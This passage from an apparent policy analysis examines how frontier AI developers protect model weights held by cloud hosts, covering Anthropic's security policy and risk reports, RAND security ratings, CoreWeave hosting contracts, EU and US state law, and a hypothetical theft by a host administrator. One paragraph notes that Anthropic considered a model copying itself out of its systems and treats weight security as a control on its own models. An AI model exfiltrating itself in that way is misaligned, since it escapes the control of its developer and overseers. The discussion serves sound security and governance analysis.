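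Another objection from the discussion applies to all three readings. Criminals commonly hack employees and use their access, so a company can't easily be highly protected against organised crime if it isn't protected against its own technical staff. Likewise, a gang that takes over an administrator's account at a host such as Google can do much of what the administrator could, and the gang is in scope even if the administrator isn't. Anthropic therefore still needs many of the controls it would use against a dishonest host, particularly those that stop anyone from acting alone.

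### Version 3 of the policy

Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification in the next version of the policy. He had also come to think the existing version was too detailed, because a company can't know in advance which measures will reduce risk most. Habryka had suggested three remedies, in order of preference: an explicit exception for major compute providers, a different word for the people Anthropic meant to exclude, or at least a clear definition of "insider".

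By February 2026 Anthropic had adopted version 3 of the RSP, under which it publishes regular reports on the risks of all its models. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, explains that earlier versions of the RSP defined ASL-3 through both broad goals and specific lists of required controls. Anthropic found the lists "overly rigid" and kept the goals.

The new description still covers corporate espionage and still excludes sophisticated insiders, defined as insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights. Karnofsky couldn't explain that wording, and "insider" itself remains undefined. The report's appendices on ASL-3 and weight security include none of Habryka's remedies and don't repeat the clause on partners' environments.

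The promise has changed more in strength than in scope. The old policy required Anthropic to evaluate whether it was highly protected. The February report says that ASL-3 safeguards "aim to be" highly protective and that the security programme "attempts" to use several layers of defence. The new wording is probably more honest, since no company can be sure of keeping every spy out. But it makes an accusation like Habryka's much harder to prove, because a company that aims for strong protection and falls short hasn't broken its promise.

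The report also changes the reason for excluding the strongest attackers. In 2025 Anthropic had expected the excluded states and powerful groups to gain little from the model. In February 2026 it wrote that defending against nation states and sophisticated insiders would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The older reason offers some reassurance about a host's executives, since a company with its own frontier model may gain little dangerous ability from another. The newer reason does not, because it concerns only what Anthropic can defend against.

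Anthropic considers six routes of attack: employees' devices, the supply chain, physical attacks, cloud infrastructure, gradually gaining extra privileges, and copying data out of its systems. Two of these clearly involve hosts. Anthropic also names ten notable controls, which the table groups by what they do. The last column is an inference from how each control works.

| Control | What it mainly stops | Effect on a host's own staff |
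|---|---|---|
| Approved software only on employees' devices; hardware login keys; sign-in only from Anthropic-managed devices | Attacks on Anthropic's employees | None if they reach the machine without signing in through Anthropic |
| A second employee approves access to weights | One dishonest or hacked employee | None on someone who copies the weights without asking |
| Privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour; requests from outside approved networks fail | Thieves with stolen credentials | Little, since the host runs the login system and the network |
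| Rules on where the cloud may store weights | Copies outside the guarded area | Little, since the host's own software enforces the rules |
| Caps on outgoing data; separation between networks | Large transfers and movement between systems | Depends on who controls the network equipment |
| Central logs with automatic alarms | Unusual activity | Only on what Anthropic is able to record |

The rule on approved networks would help against an attack like the theft of Microsoft's signing key, because a valid token alone wouldn't be enough. Most of the other controls protect Anthropic's weights from people who attack Anthropic.

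The rule that only Anthropic-managed devices can sign in to systems containing weights can't apply to the copies on Amazon Bedrock, which Anthropic can't reach. The same February report says customers can use Claude Opus 4.6, a model that requires ASL-3 protection, on Bedrock. Presumably the security controls it lists are for systems Anthropic runs itself, and AWS has equivalent controls for Bedrock, but the report doesn't describe AWS's controls.

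It also lists a version of Claude for national security work, which runs in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds. All its users need at least a Secret clearance and must work inside accredited networks. These clouds are probably much harder to steal from than an ordinary data centre. But Anthropic does not monitor how customers there use the model, so it depends on the government and AWS to notice misuse.

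Anthropic removed part of the text on two-person approval and all of a neighbouring appendix for public safety reasons. The removed text may describe measures against hosts, and there are good reasons not to publish those, but outsiders can't credit Anthropic with protections that nobody has publicly described.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The section of the *Risk Report* (2026) on changes to the RSP has headings on new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, the dates each report covers, the rules for redactions, and how the company reviews its reports. None of these headings concerns insiders or cloud providers.

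*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity commentary, identifies the models' hacking ability as the largest cause of change in the risk report, including in its appendix on weight security. Yet hacking isn't one of the four threats for which the RSP sets thresholds. Anthropic originally justified ignoring the strongest attackers on the grounds that a stolen model wouldn't make them much more dangerous, and Karnofsky was mainly thinking of terrorists. But a model that is very good at finding software flaws could be valuable even to a state or a large company that already has skilled hackers. The standard's list of excluded attackers is therefore harder to defend for such a model than for the models of early 2025.

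The August report also lists weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by Anthropic's own models. In February, Anthropic had already considered that a model might copy itself out of the company's systems. A limit on outgoing data can stop either a model or a human thief, but stopping a model has little to do with stopping a host that copies the weights from its own machines.

In the report's main admission, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, according to Gupta's news account, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. It said it was investing in stronger protections and that no leading developer had reached the level required. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the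 admission concerned models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that both kinds of attacker remained "out of scope". In 15 months, Anthropic had gone from leaving these attackers out of its standard to saying that it ought to be able to stop them and couldn't. If a host's staff are sophisticated insiders, as Karnofsky first seemed to argue, this is also an admission that Claude isn't safe from them.

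### The December 2026 report on security levels

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 on RAND's five-level scale. A Reuters summary in Daily Sabah attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify it, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how well the two companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She is now research director at an AI policy think tank, according to the Taiwanese report *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, from 聯合新聞網. She wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the companies. Better security would require them to cut systems off from outside networks, control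 their supply chains more tightly and limit employees' access, all of which would slow their work. Gupta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required" to.

According to Faisal, Anthropic disputed the article's description of the assessments and said that RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because an outsider can read Anthropic's published reports and interview former staff but can't test whether an alarm works or count the people with access to the weights. Faisal writes for a small technology site, and neither Gupta nor the Reuters summary includes the objection, so its exact wording is uncertain. Gupta reports a milder statement, in which Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies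 and governments had to keep working together. None of the accounts includes a reply from OpenAI.

The rating is still plausible. It matches Lisa Thiergart's estimate for most frontier labs, although both may draw on the same small circle of experts. It also roughly matches Anthropic's claim that its security stops most criminals and corporate spies but not the best state hackers.

A rating just below SL3 doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic is failing its ASL-3 standard. SL3 is also meant to stop disgruntled employees, whereas ASL-3 doesn't cover insiders with access to the systems that process weights. A company could meet ASL-3 and fall short of SL3 only because its own engineers could steal the weights. It could also fall short because a corporate spy could get in, which would break the ASL-3 promise. Readers can't tell from the published accounts which of SL3's requirements the companies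 failed.

They also don't mention the cloud providers. Faisal writes that RAND's scale covers every digital or physical route to stealing the weights, which in principle includes a host's data centre. An assessor who strictly applied RAND's SL3 rule on third-party services to Claude on Bedrock might well mark Anthropic down for that arrangement alone. But reviewers without access to Anthropic's internal systems are unlikely to have inspected Amazon's or Google's. The rating is best read as an estimate of the two developers' own security, and the hosts' security could be better or worse.

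## What contracts and laws require of each party

A developer can ask for a written commitment on how the host will protect the model's weights. The AI safety laws of the European Union and three American states place their main duties on the developer, so they affect a host mostly through what the developer demands of it.

### What a hosting contract can achieve

The full contracts for hosting Claude with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are secret, as are those for hosting OpenAI's models with Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, that vendors hosting its data or infrastructure must keep a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. It doesn't list the certifications or explain what happens if a vendor fails to meet these requirements. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures*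 (2026) sets minimum terms for subcontractors that provide professional services, but not for hosts.

An ordinary cloud customer gets a standard contract. In its customer agreement, for example, AWS promises reasonable security measures and generally limits its liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A frontier developer can negotiate stronger terms, and the table lists the main ones it might want.

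| Term | What it can prevent | What it only compensates | How the developer would learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum security standard | Thefts that the required precautions would stop | A theft made possible because the host skipped them | Certificates, tests or an audit; otherwise only after a theft |
| Approved sites and staff | Copies in weaker buildings; access by unvetted people | A theft at an unapproved site or by an unapproved person | The host's access records, or attestation that identifies the machine |
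| Audit and inspection | Neglect, if the host expects to be caught | Nothing, though the findings can support a claim | The inspection, which covers only what the inspector sees |
| Notice of incidents | Further copying, if the notice comes early enough | Losses caused by a late notice | Poorly, since a host that missed or hid a theft sends no notice |
| Deletion | Later theft of old copies | A theft from a copy the host should have deleted | The host's own confirmation, unless someone can check its backups |
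| Liability | Carelessness, if the host fears the bill | The developer's losses, up to any limit | Only if someone discovers the theft and traces it to the host |
| Right to withhold a model | Any theft of that model from that host | Nothing | The developer knows what it has sent |

The developer's right to withhold the model is the only contract term that doesn't depend on the host's conduct, but the developer has to use it before delivery. The other terms work best when the developer can check the host's compliance itself.

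### Two contracts with CoreWeave

CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, has filed redacted copies of two of its hosting contracts with the US securities regulator. Meta signed its *Master Services Agreement* with CoreWeave in December 2023, and OpenAI signed its own in May 2025. Neither contract's main text mentions model weights, but both contracts cover any files the customer stores on CoreWeave's machines.

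CoreWeave may not access OpenAI's files unless the law compels it to, and it must normally warn OpenAI first. OpenAI is responsible for securing its files, except where CoreWeave causes an incident by breaching the agreed security standards. Those standards are in an exhibit missing from the public text. The public text does require CoreWeave to protect OpenAI's data at least as rigorously as its own, and to keep up with industry standards such as ISO's and SOC 2, a common type of audit report on a company's controls.

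OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave treats a request for stricter security as an order for a new feature. CoreWeave has to provide it unless doing so is technologically or commercially impracticable, and OpenAI pays the cost plus a margin. This partly solves the problem of hosts that spend too little on security. But OpenAI has to know what to ask for, and CoreWeave can object that a demand such as a separate building is impracticable.

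The visible text gives OpenAI no right to audit CoreWeave. OpenAI can ask for information about the security standards and can test CoreWeave's systems by trying to break in. It has to give CoreWeave the results, which CoreWeave can keep confidential. Such tests could reveal the kind of network failures that SemiAnalysis found at smaller cloud providers, but are much less likely to reveal a dishonest administrator.

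CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI requires it to report a security incident "without undue delay", within a redacted time limit, and to preserve the evidence. This duty also covers break-ins at subcontractors' facilities, which matters if CoreWeave leases a building. CoreWeave needs OpenAI's approval to subcontract any core part of the service, unless the subcontractor is an affiliate of CoreWeave. It also promises "zero retention" of OpenAI's data, but the security standards set the details.

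Meta's contract has a clearer rule on deletion. When the contract ends, Meta can ask CoreWeave to delete all of Meta's data, including copies, after a recovery period. Meta can also cut off CoreWeave's access to that data if Meta reasonably concludes that CoreWeave has broken the contract, or if CoreWeave won't answer reasonable questions about its security. Meta can leave the contract if one of its direct competitors buys CoreWeave. OpenAI's contract also refers to a change of control, but a nearby passage is blacked out, so OpenAI's rights are unclear.

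The two contracts differ most on liability. Both limit what CoreWeave owes for a security failure, and both remove the general limit for a breach of confidentiality. Under Meta's contract, a security failure does not count as a breach of confidentiality, so the limit for security failures would apply if someone stole Meta's files because of poor security. OpenAI's contract has no such provision in its visible text, and it also lifts the limits for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The amounts are blacked out in both contracts, so the limit for a security failure could be close to the value of a frontier model or far below it.

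### Bargaining power

OpenAI was a very large customer when it negotiated these terms. Its first contract with CoreWeave, in March 2025, was worth up to $11.9 billion and also gave OpenAI $350 million of CoreWeave's stock (CoreWeave, 2025). By September the contracts totalled about $22.4 billion (CoreWeave, 2025). A host with that much revenue at stake has a strong reason to agree to a customer's security demands.

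OpenAI got better liability terms than Meta, possibly because of its size, but comparing their contracts gives only weak evidence for this. Meta is also very large, the contracts are 17 months apart, and OpenAI rented bare servers while Meta's contract covers a wider range of services. Meta was also giving away the weights of its main models in 2023, so it had less reason to insist on strong protection for them.

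A developer has much less bargaining power if it can't get enough chips elsewhere. A host with a waiting list can refuse an inspection clause and rent the machines to someone else. The developer may also depend on the host for money. Microsoft has funded OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. A host that invests in a developer has its own reason to guard the weights, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's, but it can also press the developer to accept its standard terms.

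Using several hosts lets a developer threaten to move its work, but it also adds copies of the model. In the earlier invented example, the developer and its two hosts have yearly theft risks of 1, 2 and 5 percent, for a total of 7.8 percent if attempts are independent. Suppose the developer adds a third host with a 2 percent risk and uses the competition to make the worst host improve. If the worst host's risk falls from 5 to 2.5 percent, the total falls to 7.3 percent. If it falls only to 4 percent, the total rises to 8.7 percent. Adding the third host reduces the total risk only if the worst host's risk falls below about 3.1 percent.

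### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act places the security duty on a model's "provider", usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model". The provider owes this duty even when another firm owns the data centre, and a host such as Amazon doesn't take on the duty for Claude merely by hosting it.

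The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act doesn't define "adequate". A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives more detail, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed. Signatories agree to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, including after the model goes on sale. The measures include keeping track of every stored copy, restricting physical access to data centres and using confidential computing where appropriate. A developer that rents its machines can't do most of this without the host's help, so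 it needs matching terms in its hosting contract.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the Code as providers of their own models. Signing it doesn't make them providers of Claude, although a host could become a provider by heavily retraining a model or selling it under the host's own name.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to "frontier models", which took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and place their heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares their dates and penalties.

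| Law | When it applies | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

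California defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), so a company that only hosts one doesn't qualify. New York's law also leaves out companies that only "use, deploy, license, host, or build applications on" other firms' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models therefore doesn't by itself make Microsoft responsible for them under New York's law.

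California law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers a host's employees whether or not they count as insiders, a question that was the main dispute over Anthropic's RSP. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply by describing modest precautions and following them.

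"Unreleased" is also unclear, because the law doesn't define it. If it means weights that the public can't download, it covers Claude on every cloud. If it means models that aren't yet on sale, the duty ends just as the developer starts sending copies to many data centres. The first reading makes more sense, since selling answers from a model doesn't release its weights.

The reporting rules cover very few thefts. In AGORA's copy of the law, a theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The whistleblower section uses a wider definition that includes damage to property, but it protects only employees whose job is to manage such risks. It would probably not protect a host's technician who noticed someone copying a model.

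New York's original, broader rule would have required a developer to report a theft of weights that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the legislature later replaced that version. Under the new version, as under California's law, a developer must report a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

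*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. It dates the governor's signature to 6 July 2026, while Latham & Watkins give 7 July. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows its own framework and the rest of the law's transparency rules. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't tie the fee to the result.

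These audits could reveal a good deal about hosts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, and requires a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. The passage on controls mentions the developer's "contractors", which may include hosts. An auditor could then ask Anthropic for its contract with AWS and for any security reports that AWS has provided. But the law doesn't require AWS to open its data centres to the auditor, and Anthropic can arrange a visit only if its contract allows one. Anthropic can also redact security details from the public version of the report.

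### A withdrawn rule for data centres

The AI diffusion rule, which the US Commerce Department published in January 2025, would have placed security duties on data centres themselves. The rule mainly controlled exports of advanced chips. Operators that wanted to put large numbers of these chips in many foreign countries could apply for a special approval, which required them to meet security conditions based partly on FedRAMP High. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models.

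On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

The approach had an advantage over the state laws, because a secure data centre protects every model in it, whoever trained the model. The government could also refuse chips to a host that didn't comply, which is a much stronger threat than a $1 million fine. But the rule was aimed at data centres abroad, so it would have done little to protect weights stored in ordinary American ones.

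### Whose models the safety frameworks cover

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI all have safety frameworks comparable to Anthropic's. California can fine a large developer that breaks the framework it publishes under the state's law, so part of this self-regulation is enforceable. But the law only requires the framework to cover the developer's own models.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels (SL). Its 2025 versions recommend security around SL2 for several dangerous abilities and up to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. Google can apply these recommendations to the data centres that run Gemini, but the framework doesn't commit Google to giving Anthropic the same protection for Claude.

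Amazon's framework, published in February 2025, covers only the frontier models that Amazon develops. It describes protections such as the Nitro system, which AWS also provides to its customers, so Claude on Bedrock probably benefits from some of the same precautions, though the framework doesn't promise this. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published the same month, also covers only Microsoft's own most advanced models. If Microsoft guarded OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights less well than its own, those companies would have to rely on their contracts.

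OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to stronger security as a model's dangerous abilities increase. Administrators at a host such as Microsoft or Amazon have to follow the framework only if the host has accepted the same rules in a contract.

Anthropic says it uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to comply with California's SB 53, and that its RSP remains voluntary. A host's failure to meet a promise in the RSP would therefore not automatically violate SB 53. Anthropic could still be fined for a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risks, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

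### If a host's administrator stole a model

Suppose an administrator at a cloud provider copies a frontier model from a serving machine and sells it to a criminal group. The model is on sale in Europe and the United States, and nobody has been hurt yet. The provider finds the copying in its logs a week later.

If their contract resembles OpenAI's with CoreWeave, the provider would first have to tell the developer that the weights had been stolen. A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice would then have five days from learning of the theft to report it to the European AI Office. The developer wouldn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident in any of the three states. Even if the weights were worth more than $1 billion, the theft alone wouldn't count as a catastrophe under these laws, because the model itself has to do something harmful, such as help to create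 a biological weapon.

If the criminals later used the model to injure someone, the developer would have 15 days to report the incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but it might not know that they had used its model. The cloud provider may also have duties under general security laws. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud providers to report significant incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. A provider listed on a US stock exchange generally has to tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

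Under the three state AI laws, a state could fine a developer for breaking its own framework, misleading the public or failing to make a required report, but not simply because someone stole its model. California's maximum fine is $1 million, less than 0.005% of OpenAI's $22.4 billion in contracts with CoreWeave. The European Commission could impose a far larger fine if the developer's cybersecurity was inadequate. The cloud provider would face no fine under the state laws for losing a developer's model, though a regulator might fine it under NIS2. The administrator could go to prison for stealing trade secrets.

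The developer could sue the provider for breach of contract. Under a contract like OpenAI's, the result would depend on how a court classified the theft. The provider would argue that the administrator acted for himself and that it had at most breached its security standards. If the court agreed, the limit for security failures would apply and the developer couldn't recover its own lost revenue. The developer would argue that the provider had breached its duty of confidentiality, in which case neither restriction would apply. That argument would be much harder to make under Meta's contract, which separates security failures from breaches of confidentiality.

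Victims of the criminals would be in a weaker position. Illinois's law gives them no right to sue, as Latham & Watkins note, and neither does New York's, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. In California, only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties. Victims could still try an ordinary negligence claim against the developer or the provider, but they would have to show that the stolen model contributed to their injury.

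None of these reports, fines or lawsuits would get the model back. The developer could cancel the administrator's passwords and change the encryption keys, but the criminals' decrypted copy would keep working. A court could order the administrator to surrender his copies and order anyone else it identified to delete theirs. But the criminals may be in another country, and neither the court nor the developer could tell how many more copies they had made.
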